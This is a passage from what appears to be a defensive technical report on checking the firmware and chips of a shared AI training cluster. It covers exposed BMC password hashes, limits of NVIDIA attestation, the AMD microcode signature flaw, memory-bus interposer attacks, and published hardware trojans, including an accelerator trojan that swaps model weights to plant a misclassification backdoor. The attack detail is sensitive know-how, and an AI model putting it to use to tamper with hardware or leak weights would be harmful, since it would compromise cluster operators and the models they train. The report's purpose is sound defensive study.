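Of the hosts that answered, 40,634 were running IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. Of those, 24,129 (59%) gave a password hash to a stranger. The hash is computed partly from the password, so an attacker can test guesses against it on another computer without causing failed logins. The protocol requires the controller to send the hash, so an update can't remove the problem while IPMI stays on.

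Other counts give different shares. Another slide in the same talk lists 50,945 hosts running IPMI and 23,288 hashes, or 46%. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a separate study in which the security firm Lava got hashes from 24,650 of 36,872 controllers, or 67%. Lava also tested two controllers at an American company that rents out GPU servers and recovered the factory passwords of both.

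These counts would not include an isolated AI cluster, because nobody could reach it from the internet. Its controllers could be better or worse protected than those in the survey. Moore warns of survivor bias in the internet figures, and his sample from inside company networks looks worse, with 85% of the devices running IPMI (61,817 of 72,996) giving out a hash. The sample came from customers of runZero, the company he co-founded, and he does not say how many of the machines train AI models. Still, the sample suggests that operators are careless with controllers they believe nobody outside can reach.

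The survey also measures how easily a stranger could break into a controller. It does not measure how many controllers already contain an implant, which a member that writes the firmware could add without needing a password.

### Searching firmware with language models

Moore also used language models to search BMC firmware for flaws. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and the models helped unpack them, translate the machine code into something like source code, and list suspicious passages. He then tried to refute each suspected flaw, ran some of the firmware in emulators, and tested the remaining suspected flaws on nine physical servers.

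The work took about a month and used 38 billion tokens, half of them on measurement at scale. It uncovered 123 confirmed flaws, 23 of which he rated critical or high. They include login bypasses in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware that NVIDIA and others build on. A runZero post, also called *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), disclosed these bypasses in September.

C could apply the same method to the images it collects, but should use several models. Moore gave eight models the same piece of iLO 4 firmware, in which he was tracking twelve issues. All eight found the same six issues, but two others were each found by only one model.

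Some firmware is hard to analyze this way. Only 168 of the 282 versions unpacked into a complete file system. Moore could read some of the others by other methods, but he found no way to read Huawei's older BMC firmware offline, because it is encrypted with a key held in a secure chip on the board. C could make readable firmware a condition of purchase.

C also can't tell from finding a flaw whether somebody put it there on purpose. An attacker who writes firmware could leave out a length check, which would do the same job as an obvious backdoor but look like a mistake. So C should ask for every serious flaw to be fixed, whatever its origin.

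### Isolating the management network

C's inspectors should begin by tracing the cables and checking what is active on each host's own port. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that a BMC with a shared port can lose its settings and pick up an address on whatever network the port is plugged into. Each controller should use a dedicated port on a management network with no route to the internet or to the training network. Moore recommends giving each controller its own segment, so that a compromised one can't attack the rest.

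Isolating a baseboard management controller on its own network keeps outsiders from reaching it and blocks one way of sending data out. It leaves open the routes through the host and the internal bus, and it won't stop an implant that was present on delivery and activates on a particular date.

### Reading the flash chip

Next, C needs to know what firmware is installed. Inspectors shouldn't rely on the controller to report this, as iLOBleed shows. They should cut the mains power, open the server, and copy the flash chip's contents with an external reader. According to Critical Insight, HPE gives owners no normal way to read iLO 4's firmware, so on those servers C would need HPE's agreement or would have to work on the chip itself.

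Copying an image is quick. Ivanov reports that one Supermicro image totals 64 megabytes, which would take about a minute to copy at 10 megabits per second. Most of the cost comes from taking servers out of service and opening them without damage.

C could therefore read a random sample of controllers. If one in 20 contains an implant, reading 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered controller. But if an attacker altered only one controller out of 1,000, C would have to read 950 for the same chance. A clean sample is good evidence against tampering across the fleet but could easily miss one targeted server, so C should also read the controllers in any servers with special access, such as those that store checkpoints, and in any that a technician has recently repaired.

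Reading the controller's flash chip misses an implant that exists only in the controller's working memory, because cutting the power erases that memory. It also misses implants in other parts, including any chip added to the board, as alleged in a disputed 2018 press report about Supermicro. The host's firmware is usually on a separate flash chip, which inspectors should copy during the same visit. A more elaborate attack could use a counterfeit flash chip that returns clean contents when inspectors read it, though none of the documented cases did this.

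### Comparing the images

C can compare the copies with one another first, since this requires no help from A. Servers of the same model with the same firmware version should have identical program code. Their settings, accounts, keys and logs will differ, so inspectors have to separate out those areas before comparing the copies.

An implant could hide in the areas that differ, so C should not ignore them. Moore showed that, on about four generations of hardware, a tampered settings backup could make the controller run an attacker's code at every start. The firmware did not change, and resetting the controller did not remove the code. C should either erase the writable areas and create the settings from scratch, or account for every file in those areas.

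Comparing the firmware on different servers catches tampering with some of them, but if B's factory installed the same altered image on every server, all the copies would match. C should also compare the copies with the update file that A published, which would reveal a change made in the factory. If A's published file contains the implant, C would have to rebuild the firmware from source to find it.

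As with compilers, that requires the source code and a reproducible build. If a company like AMI supplies the firmware, the members would also need that company's agreement.

### Recording traffic and switching features off

C should record management traffic at a network switch that it controls, since an implant could alter the controller's own logs. The recording would show a controller contacting an unexpected address, a technician installing firmware outside an agreed maintenance period, or someone requesting password hashes. Requests for hashes may leave no trace on the controller because they happen before any login.

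Encryption hides the contents of most commands, so C would often see only who communicated with whom, when, and how much data they sent. Commands from the host to its own BMC never cross the management network. A malicious update from A would also look like ordinary maintenance in C's recordings, because it arrives through the approved channel at the approved time.

The members can then turn off whatever they don't use. Moore first recommends disabling IPMI and the channel that lets the host command the BMC without a password. He suggests managing servers only through Redfish, IPMI's newer replacement. These steps remove most of the known ways into the BMC, but the MegaRAC flaw on CISA's list was in Redfish, and his survey found Redfish running on twice as many hosts as IPMI.

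C should also ask for the virtual disk and remote keyboard to be turned off during a run, and for a password on the host's firmware settings. NVIDIA's researchers note that such a password would stop someone from turning off Secure Boot through the settings menu. It would not have stopped their other method, which was to write directly to the flash chip.

All of these switches are settings in the BMC's firmware, so an implant could show a feature as disabled while leaving it on. C can test from outside whether a network service still responds, but it has no equally simple test for the connections inside the server. Unplugging the management cable during a run is more reliable, but a technician then has to visit every server that needs a restart. Operators can't remove the BMC, because they depend on it to monitor temperature and power.

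## Checking accelerator firmware and attestation

Inspectors can copy a BMC's firmware from its flash chip, but an accelerator's firmware is harder to collect. Part of it is fixed in the chip, part is in flash memory on the board, and part comes from the host's disk each time the driver starts. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about which firmware it is running, lets C check thousands of accelerators without opening them, but the device's manufacturer controls nearly every step of that check.

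### The firmware in an accelerator and its host

NVIDIA has published little about the small processors inside its chips. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the H100's design by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. At startup, code fixed in the circuits checks the firmware of a security processor. The driver then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the accelerator, and the security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before starting it. Another processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming work and probably signs the attestation reports. The researchers could not be certain which processor signs them, because NVIDIA gave that job to the first security processor in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents.

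| Firmware | Location | Signer | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Chip circuits and flash on the accelerator board | NVIDIA; nobody can change the part in the circuits | Decides which other firmware may start |
| GSP firmware | Driver package on the host's disk | NVIDIA | Copies data into and out of the accelerator's memory |
| Network-card firmware | Flash on the card | C must ask | Traffic between servers, and any host memory the IOMMU allows |
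| Processor microcode | Host processor, with patches loaded at startup | AMD or Intel | How the processor carries out each instruction |

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware on the accelerator. NVIDIA has not published the source code. With an earlier chip, the T4, it also began encrypting firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws. Encryption would also stop C's reviewers from searching the firmware.

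The GSP firmware, which manages the accelerator, comes with the driver. C can therefore record a hash of the firmware file before installation. A driver update can also replace the firmware, so C should review the driver and firmware together.

### Attestation step by step

For an NVIDIA accelerator, the process works as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
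2. NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine device. C's verifier, the program that checks the evidence, follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one.
3. When the accelerator starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements. It combines some of these with its permanent secret to derive a signing key, and certifies that key with the permanent one.
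4. The verifier sends a random number. The accelerator returns a signed report that contains the number and 64 measurement records. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares them with the report.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for recent network cards and for the switch chip that connects accelerators.

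### What a successful check proves

In symbols, the last step checks that

$$h_{\text{device}} = h_{\text{vendor}}$$

where $h_{\text{device}}$ is the hash the device reports and $h_{\text{vendor}}$ is the one NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls the published values "golden" measurements, but nothing shows that the firmware behind them is clean. NVIDIA generates them when it builds the driver and the accelerator's boot firmware. If the build contains an implant, the published value is the hash of firmware with the implant in it, and the check succeeds.

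Attestation therefore protects C against a thief or an intruder who changes the firmware but doesn't have NVIDIA's signing key. Red Hat (2026) gives it a similarly narrow purpose, ensuring that the device's owner has not tampered with the firmware. If A plays NVIDIA's role, attestation doesn't protect C against A, because A could sign code that leaks weights or reports the chip's location. Chinese regulators raised this suspicion about NVIDIA's H20 chips in 2025, and NVIDIA denied it.

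A also wrote the code that takes the measurements, so A could make a device report the expected hash while running other code. An open root-of-trust design would let C read the measurement code. If A secretly kept a copy of a device's private key, A could use any computer to sign a convincing report. C should ask where the keys are created, because B's factory might be able to copy them too.

If C uses NVIDIA's remote verification service, A also delivers the verdict, so C should run its own verifier. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-site system for networks with no outside connection, available only by agreement with NVIDIA. Nertney warns that a local copy of the revocation data can go out of date.

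Attestation still saves C a lot of work. If every accelerator reports the same measurements and C trusts the measuring code, C has to study one set of firmware instead of thousands.

### AMD's microcode signature flaw

All of this assumes that devices reject code without a valid signature. In 2024, researchers at Google found that AMD's processors could accept microcode that AMD had not signed. According to Google's account, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the flaw arose because AMD used a function as a secure hash although it was not designed as one. The function relied on a secret key that was the same in every processor, so learning it from one processor compromised the others. The key was an example printed in a NIST publication, and AMD had reused it for several generations of processors.

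Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google showed that they could change how ordinary instructions behave. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* notes that an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, and could then break the protections of AMD's confidential computing, a mode that shields a running program and its data from whoever operates the machine. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects five generations of processor, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete fix requires new host firmware from the equipment maker.

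The flaw does not affect the GB300 rack's Arm-based host processors. But many accelerator servers, including the one on which Gu and colleagues tested the H100, have AMD processors. The case gives C a reason to review how a device checks signatures as well as who holds the key. An independent cryptographer who had seen AMD's design would probably have objected to the shared key.

### Physical attacks on attestation

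Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe a physical attack that they disclosed in October 2025. They put a small device between a memory module and the server's board to observe encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put such equipment at around $170,000. Because the encryption always turned the same data into the same pattern, they could extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and then sign reports for machines with no protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes three minutes.

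The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine report from a different computer, which worked because nothing tied the report to the machine being checked. A draft standard at the IETF, the internet standards body, would combine the evidence from an Intel host and its NVIDIA accelerators into one result.

The vendors do not consider this their problem to solve. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors.

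That position is reasonable if a company rents machines from a cloud provider whose buildings it trusts. In a joint project, the member that hosts the cluster has physical access and may be the one C wants to check. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that attestation confirms what code is running but not where. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. C's inspectors could record every chip's identity certificate at acceptance and reject reports from any other chip. They would also need to seal the servers, because somebody could extract the key from a listed processor.

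### Gaps in NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts data travelling between the host and the accelerator. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of the driver's commands to the GSP but left most of the surrounding information readable. Someone who controls the host could see when the driver sends commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them.

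The researchers also read all 4.2 million addresses in the accelerator's control area. With the protection off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. With it on, 1,042 addresses (0.02%) still did, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those addresses are for. They could not determine how NVIDIA protects the data that CUDA programs exchange with the accelerator, because that software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

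*The Serialized Bridge*, by Yin and Wang (2026), covers the newer B300. Several accelerators in a server communicate through switches, and a program on the host sets the routes. A user can check the host processor's evidence and each accelerator's mode, but cannot confirm which version of that program is running or which routes it has set. Large training runs depend on these connections, so C should ask for the attestation evidence to include both.

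In Yin and Wang's tests, matrix multiplication in confidential mode ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but data transfers between host and accelerator fell to about a fifth of normal speed for a single program. Throughput when serving a language model fell by 13% to 27%. Most of the figures come from single runs. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. They did not measure training, which might slow down less because more of its work stays on the accelerators. They also did not test the network between servers, which a large training run would use heavily.

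### Four ways to control updates

Attestation can tell C when firmware has changed, but the members have to decide which changes to allow.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still get through | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source in escrow, rebuilt by each member | Firmware that differs from its source | An implant in the source that reviewers miss | A's source code and build tools |
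| Joint signing | An update that only one member approved | Anything the signers fail to notice | Devices or hosts that demand several signatures |
| Frozen versions | Implants that arrive after acceptance | Existing implants and known flaws | A check of exact versions |
| Staged updates | Faults that appear quickly | An implant that waits | Test machines outside the run |

Escrow means that A deposits its source with a third party or in a secure room where the other members can use it. If the build is reproducible, C can hash its own result and check that

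$$h_{\text{device}} = h_{\text{rebuilt}}$$

This replaces A's reference value with one that C computed. A would have to explain which component each measurement covers, and C would have to leave A's signature out of the comparison or attach it to the rebuilt file. C would still rely on the code that takes the measurements, part of which is built into the chip's circuits.

Joint signing is harder to add, because the H100 accepts firmware on NVIDIA's signature alone. NVIDIA lets customers add their own certificates to one of its network processors, BlueField-3, but those certificates support attestation and do not let customers approve or reject updates. The members could instead enforce joint signing on the host. Most servers let their owner choose which keys the host accepts at startup, so the members could require several signatures on the disk image that contains the driver and the GSP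 firmware. This check would not cover firmware in flash, and a compromised BMC might disable it.

The members also have to decide how many signatures to require. If $n$ members hold keys and an update needs $k$ signatures, any $k$ members can approve a malicious update, and any $n-k+1$ can block a necessary one. With three members and two required signatures, any two can approve an update that the third opposes. If all three must sign, any one of them can block a security fix.

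For a freeze to work, the verifier must accept only one exact version. Otherwise an intruder could install an older version with a known flaw and a valid signature. C can make this check because NVIDIA's published reference values are specific to each version, as an IETF wiki page shows. But A could revoke the certificate behind the frozen version's reference values, and a verifier that follows NVIDIA's revocation service would then reject that firmware. The members should agree in advance who decides what to do in that case.

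Staged updates are a poor defence against a deliberate implant, which can stay dormant until every machine has the update. They are also risky on live machines, because a single server may hold enough of the model to leak something valuable or corrupt the shared weights. C should test updates on separate machines and use the waiting time to rebuild and review them.

### Freezing firmware or patching it

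A firmware freeze can leave many known flaws unpatched. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) listed 19 flaws in AMD server platforms, three of them rated high severity. Some affected the IOMMU and AMD's confidential computing, and every affected board needed new host firmware.

The dates of the AMD microcode flaw show how long a frozen run could remain exposed. AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December 2024. Google announced the flaw on 3 February 2025 and released details and tools on 5 March. If a 90-day run had begun on 17 December with all firmware frozen, the flaw would have been public for the last 42 days and the tools for the last 12.

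Installing the fix in December would have carried a different risk. AMD's customers had to keep it confidential, so outsiders could not review it. Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers who found the flaw, wrote that he was first allowed to see the patch in January, after a board maker had released it early. A malicious maintainer could exploit such a moment, when customers have an urgent reason to install code that few people can examine.

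A rough calculation can help the members choose. Let $q$ be the chance per day that somebody exploits the known flaw, $d$ the number of days a review takes, $m$ the chance that the update is malicious, and $r$ the chance that the review would catch it if so. If either event would do equal harm, C should install the update without waiting when

$$qd > mr$$

If, for illustration, one update in 500 is malicious and a 14-day review catches half of these, waiting is better as long as the daily chance of an attack is below about 1 in 14,000. An isolated cluster with few administrators might meet that condition for a flaw that requires administrator rights, at least until tools to exploit it become public. If C has no source code, $r$ may be close to zero and a delay achieves little. Escrow makes a freeze more useful because it lets C review the source code during the delay.

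C's best policy is to freeze by default and handle each fix separately. If the members can switch off the faulty feature or restrict access to it, they can postpone the update until the run ends. Otherwise they should pause at a checkpoint, record its hash, install the reviewed update and repeat the attestation before resuming. A should supply security fixes separately from new features, so that the project's reviewers have fewer changes to read. It should also let them see the fixes during the confidential period. If an emergency forces the members to install a fix before the review is complete, C should prioritize rechecking the training steps that ran on it.

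## Trojans that researchers have built into real chips

C's checks on compilers, kernels and firmware all assume that the chips run that software faithfully, so C needs to know how practical hardware trojans are.

Researchers have openly built several hardware trojans, some much closer to a real attack than others. The most convincing are in altered chips that a factory has made. Others run on programmable chips (FPGAs), whose owners can rearrange the circuits after manufacture, so the hardware is real but no factory had to produce the trojan. Some exist only in simulation or as a layout, the drawing that shows a factory where every transistor and wire goes.

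Fabrication matters because simulations can be incomplete or inaccurate. Yang, Hicks and colleagues made a chip for *A2* (2016) partly because no existing tool could fully simulate their trojan. Perez and Pagliarini measured their own chip in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) and found that one trojan's signal was less than a third as strong as planned. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues used a programmable chip in *Evil from Within* (2023) instead of fabricating one. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, the 2013 proposal by Georg Becker and colleagues, and the Ibex backdoor by Dorschel and colleagues appear to have remained designs.

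| Kind | Work | Year | Process size | What changed | Size of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Yang and colleagues | 2016 | 65 nm | Processor | As little as one gate; under 0.08% of the chip's area | Gives an ordinary program full rights |
| Fabricated | Perez and Pagliarini | 2021 | 65 nm | Four encryption circuits | Roughly 1 to 12 percentage points more of each circuit's area filled | Leaks the secret key through power use |
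| Programmable | Warnecke and colleagues | 2023 | n/a | Machine learning accelerator | 0.24% more circuitry | Makes a model misread stop signs |
| Design only | Becker and colleagues | 2013 | n/a | Random number generator | No added gates or wires | Weakens encryption |
| Design only | Dorschel and colleagues | 2026 | n/a | Small processor | Cells swapped for look-alikes | Gives a program rights it should not have |

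Trojans that exist only as designs are still useful for testing detection tools. The public test circuits are much smaller than real products, so Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband generated trojan-like patterns in very large circuits (*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, 2025). Representative machine learning detectors failed to find the patterns.

Researchers had demonstrated hardware attacks before A2, so a feature in Communications of the ACM overstated its novelty by presenting it as the point at which such attacks stopped being theoretical. In 2008 researchers demonstrated a backdoor in a SPARC processor on a programmable chip running Linux. Perez and Pagliarini cite a 2013 trojan in fabricated wireless encryption chips, and *Red team vs. blue team hardware trojan analysis* (Muehlberghuber, Gürkaynak and colleagues, 2013) reported detecting a trojan on a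 fabricated chip. Yang and colleagues make the narrower claim that their A2 chip was the first openly malicious processor to be fabricated.

### A2 and its stored charge

A processor keeps a bit that records whether the current program has the operating system's full rights. A2 lets a program without those rights change that bit.

The hard part of designing such a trojan is making a trigger that is rarely set off but small enough for inspectors to miss. A digital trigger can count a long series of unusual events, but counters take up space. Yang and colleagues designed a digital version of A2 for comparison, and it needed 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. The smallest earlier digital trojan with the same effect needed only 25 gates, but two rare events were enough to set it off.

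A2 replaces the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a particular wire in the processor switches, a little charge moves into the capacitor, and between switches some of it leaks away. Suppose that each switch closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between the capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage $V_s$. If the switches come so fast that leakage hardly matters, the voltage after $n$ of them is

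$$V_n = V_s\left(1-(1-k)^n\right)$$

If $k = 0.1$, for example, one switch charges the capacitor to 10% of the supply voltage and ten charge it to 65%. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the trojan changes the privilege bit. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the charge leaks away before it builds up. An attacker's program can switch the wire rapidly without special rights.

On the fabricated chips, the trigger fired after the wire had switched 7 to 14 times on average, depending on the trigger's design and how fast the wire switched. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary test programs never set it off at any of those temperatures. Measuring power would not have helped an inspector much, because the trigger used at most half a microwatt in simulations, while the processor's measured consumption varied by up to 3 microwatts.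 The processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts while running the test programs.

The experiment was easier than a real attack in a factory would be. Yang and colleagues produced the processor's layout themselves, so they knew what each wire did, whereas a factory employee would see an unlabelled layout. They did find the privilege bit in an unlabelled version of the circuit by running test programs, and they expect a factory employee could carry out the attack with more effort. Their processor, the open-source OR1200, is also far simpler than the host processors in an AI server. They argue, without having tested it, that a complex processor would offer an attacker more suitable wires, though its duplicate units could make the trigger less reliable.

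Someone also has to run the program that triggers A2. On a training cluster, that program could be hidden in a kernel library or in a job that a member submits. If B planted the trojan but only A and C could run software on the cluster, B would need another way to get the program run. This would be easier for A, which designs chips and also writes the libraries. C's software checks can't find a trojan like A2, but they can make it harder to use.

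A could also protect its layouts against B. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) propose surrounding the wires most important to security with guard wires, which an attacker could not cut or move without leaving measurable traces. When they used software to estimate how exposed a layout was to tampering, the guard wires stopped A2 with an overhead of about 1%. They did not test the method on a fabricated chip, and it assumes an honest designer, so it would not protect C against A.

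### Adding a trojan to a finished layout

Rekhi and colleagues rated manufacturers a smaller threat than designers, partly because a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout. Perez and Pagliarini measured how hard that is by playing the role of a single dishonest factory employee who has the layout but none of the designer's other files.

The researchers targeted a test chip with four encryption circuits. Two used AES, the most common encryption standard, and two used Present, a cipher for small devices. Each cipher had a slow version and a fast one, and the researchers deliberately chose crowded layouts with little free space.

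After each encryption, the trojan turns on a small oscillator whose speed depends on two bits of the secret key. A faster oscillator uses more power, so somebody measuring the chip's power use sees one of four levels, which reveals the two bits. Reading a 128-bit AES key this way takes 64 steps. The encryption stays correct, so the chip would pass any test that checks only its outputs.

Perez and Pagliarini added the trojans with an ordinary feature of chip design software that engineers use for late corrections. Recovering the list of gates and connections from the layout took 17 minutes, estimating the chip's speed and power use took 48, and inserting all four trojans took 6. The total was 1 hour and 11 minutes, while producing the original layout from the circuit's description took more than five hours. The total excludes the time needed to find the key in the layout, which depends on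 the attacker's skill and could be much longer for an unfamiliar design. AES is fairly easy to recognise because its structure is so regular.

All 25 sample chips leaked their keys. The signal was weak only in the fast AES circuit, where the software had to spread the trojan's parts widely to fit them in. Even there, the four levels could be told apart on any single chip.

This is good evidence that a factory employee could insert a working trojan in the time available, but weaker evidence that the same trojan would work in an accelerator. The researchers could switch off the test chip's other encryption circuits while they measured one, and the oscillators used at most about 250 microwatts. A large AI accelerator uses around a kilowatt, four million times as much, and its consumption changes constantly. The attacker would probably need a stronger signal, which others could also notice more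 easily. The attacker would also need to measure the power inside the building, which the member that hosts the cluster could do more easily than anyone else.

### Changing transistors without adding any

A stealthier attack leaves every gate and wire where the designer put it. Transistors work because the manufacturer adds small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to the silicon. Becker and colleagues proposed changing the dopants in selected transistors so that a gate behaves as if one of its inputs were always 0 or always 1. They applied the idea to Intel's published design for a random number generator, which supplies numbers for encryption keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can guess the keys.

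In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues fabricated circuits with changes of this kind and showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that a microscope could reveal them. Later papers disagree about how hard this is. Yang and colleagues write that an inspector must strip the chip down to its lowest layers and image it with an electron microscope, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal wiring. Trippel and colleagues write that optical microscopy is enough. Dorschel and colleagues also refer to electron microscopy and expect that getting good images of the dopants across a whole chip would be costly. C should plan for the higher cost until somebody shows that optical microscopy works on a modern accelerator.

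With dopant changes, the attacker can only alter existing circuits, which makes a rare trigger difficult to build, so the fault may be active all the time and show up in ordinary testing. A2 adds a gate, which an inspector could in principle see, but this gives the attacker a trigger that testers are very unlikely to set off.

Yang and colleagues describe a later design that gets around this by making a dopant change take effect only when the supply voltage dips. The attacker then needs control over the power supply, which a compromised BMC might provide in a training cluster, since some BMCs can change a server's voltage settings. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this combination, but the possibility is a reason for C to record voltage changes as well as firmware updates.

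### A trojan in a machine learning accelerator

A trojan that controls a processor can interfere with AI only through the software. Warnecke and colleagues put their trojan in the accelerator itself, a commercial Xilinx design that runs on a programmable chip. Xilinx encrypts the design before distributing it, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses. The researchers conclude that an attacker could decrypt the design, change it and re-encrypt it, so a circuit design that A licenses from another firm could be compromised before it reaches A.

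The accelerator is too small to hold a whole model, so it fetches the weights from memory in pieces. The trojan detects pieces that come from particular memory addresses and replaces a few weights as they arrive. The copy in memory never changes, so C could hash the stored model before and after a run and get the expected result both times, even though the accelerator ran a different model.

Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan that does nothing until somebody loads replacement weights into it. This supports the knowledge-gap argument, because the circuit alone was not enough. The attacker has to tamper with the accelerator's design, later obtain the trained model, work out which weights to replace, and then get access to the device again. The attacker doesn't need the training data, and for the demonstration the researchers took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city.

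Their model recognised German traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, it classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time when a patch covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on that accelerator, and the trojan did not slow the chip down. The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that figure matches their share of the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer, where the changes were made. Their share of the whole model would be far smaller. In a separate test without the hardware, changing five of the more than 10 million weights in one layer of a face recognition model was enough for a 90% success rate.

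Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software. C could require an exact match here, because this accelerator uses 8-bit whole-number arithmetic and rounding would not explain a difference. The trojan replaces the weights on every run, with or without the patch, so small discrepancies should appear on many ordinary images too. Warnecke and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator so that the trojan replaces the wrong ones, which would disrupt the attack but not reveal the trojan.

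The experiment concerned a trained model in use. Warnecke and colleagues list earlier accelerator trojans, such as ones that lower a model's accuracy or respond to particular values between its layers, and these also seem to target models in use. C can escape such a trojan by moving the weights to other hardware, as with the ImpNet backdoor.

Training would be harder to attack this way. The weights change at every step, so a stored list of replacements would soon be out of date, and a large model's weights are spread over many accelerators. Feeding in outdated weights could still degrade the model, but implanting a chosen behaviour would require a constant supply of new values.

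None of the demonstrations described here used training hardware to implant a chosen behaviour in a large model. The more realistic danger for C is a trojan as small as A2 that lets an attacker control a host processor and, through it, the training software.

### Alleged implants in commercial hardware

One well-known allegation concerns the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses that customers had already bought. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported that it contained a backdoor. They said that anyone who knew a secret key could use the chip's test port to read or change information that its owner had locked. Some press coverage suggested Chinese sabotage. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security, and critics thought the port was left over from factory testing.

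The disagreement is largely about intent, which matters less to C than to a court, because an undocumented test port could be just as useful to an intruder whether or not its designer meant to help one. C should ask A to list every test port on the accelerator and explain how A locks each one before delivery.

In October 2018 Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made in China for Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it and called for a retraction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips or other technical proof. The report describes an extra part on a board, which an inspector could find more easily than a change inside a chip.

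There is better evidence of tampering during delivery. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 show that the US National Security Agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers and installed firmware implants before sending them on. The agency also had USB plugs with hidden radio transmitters. These cases involved firmware and added devices, which C can look for without taking a chip apart.

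Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious trojan in the circuits of a commercial chip. Attackers may have found easier methods, which would fit the NSA documents. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such trojans exist, because hardly anyone looks for them. Perez and Pagliarini note that the industry does not routinely take finished chips apart to check them against their layouts.

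## Inspecting chips for altered circuits

C's inspectors could look for altered circuits in finished chips. The standard method, which destroys the chip, is to take it apart, image its circuits with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the layout.

### Grinding, imaging and comparing

A chip's transistors are in its lowest layer, beneath many layers of metal wiring, so inspectors start from the back. They mill away most of the silicon, dissolve the rest with a chemical, and photograph the exposed cells. Software stitches the images together, lines them up with the layout, and checks whether each cell looks like the type specified for its position.

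In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspection could find altered circuits in four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). They could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design files as tampering in a factory. Each chip's files had ten changes at random positions, and the inspecting team did not know what or where they were.

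The software looked for added cells in places where the layout had only filler, which does no computing. Vias, small metal contacts that appear as bright dots, would indicate a logic cell there because filler has none. It looked for swapped cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of its supposed type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
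| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of analysis | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused some of the 517 false alarms. On a chip with such small features, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes designed for imaging chips. The hours in the table exclude milling and etching.

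### Cells that look alike

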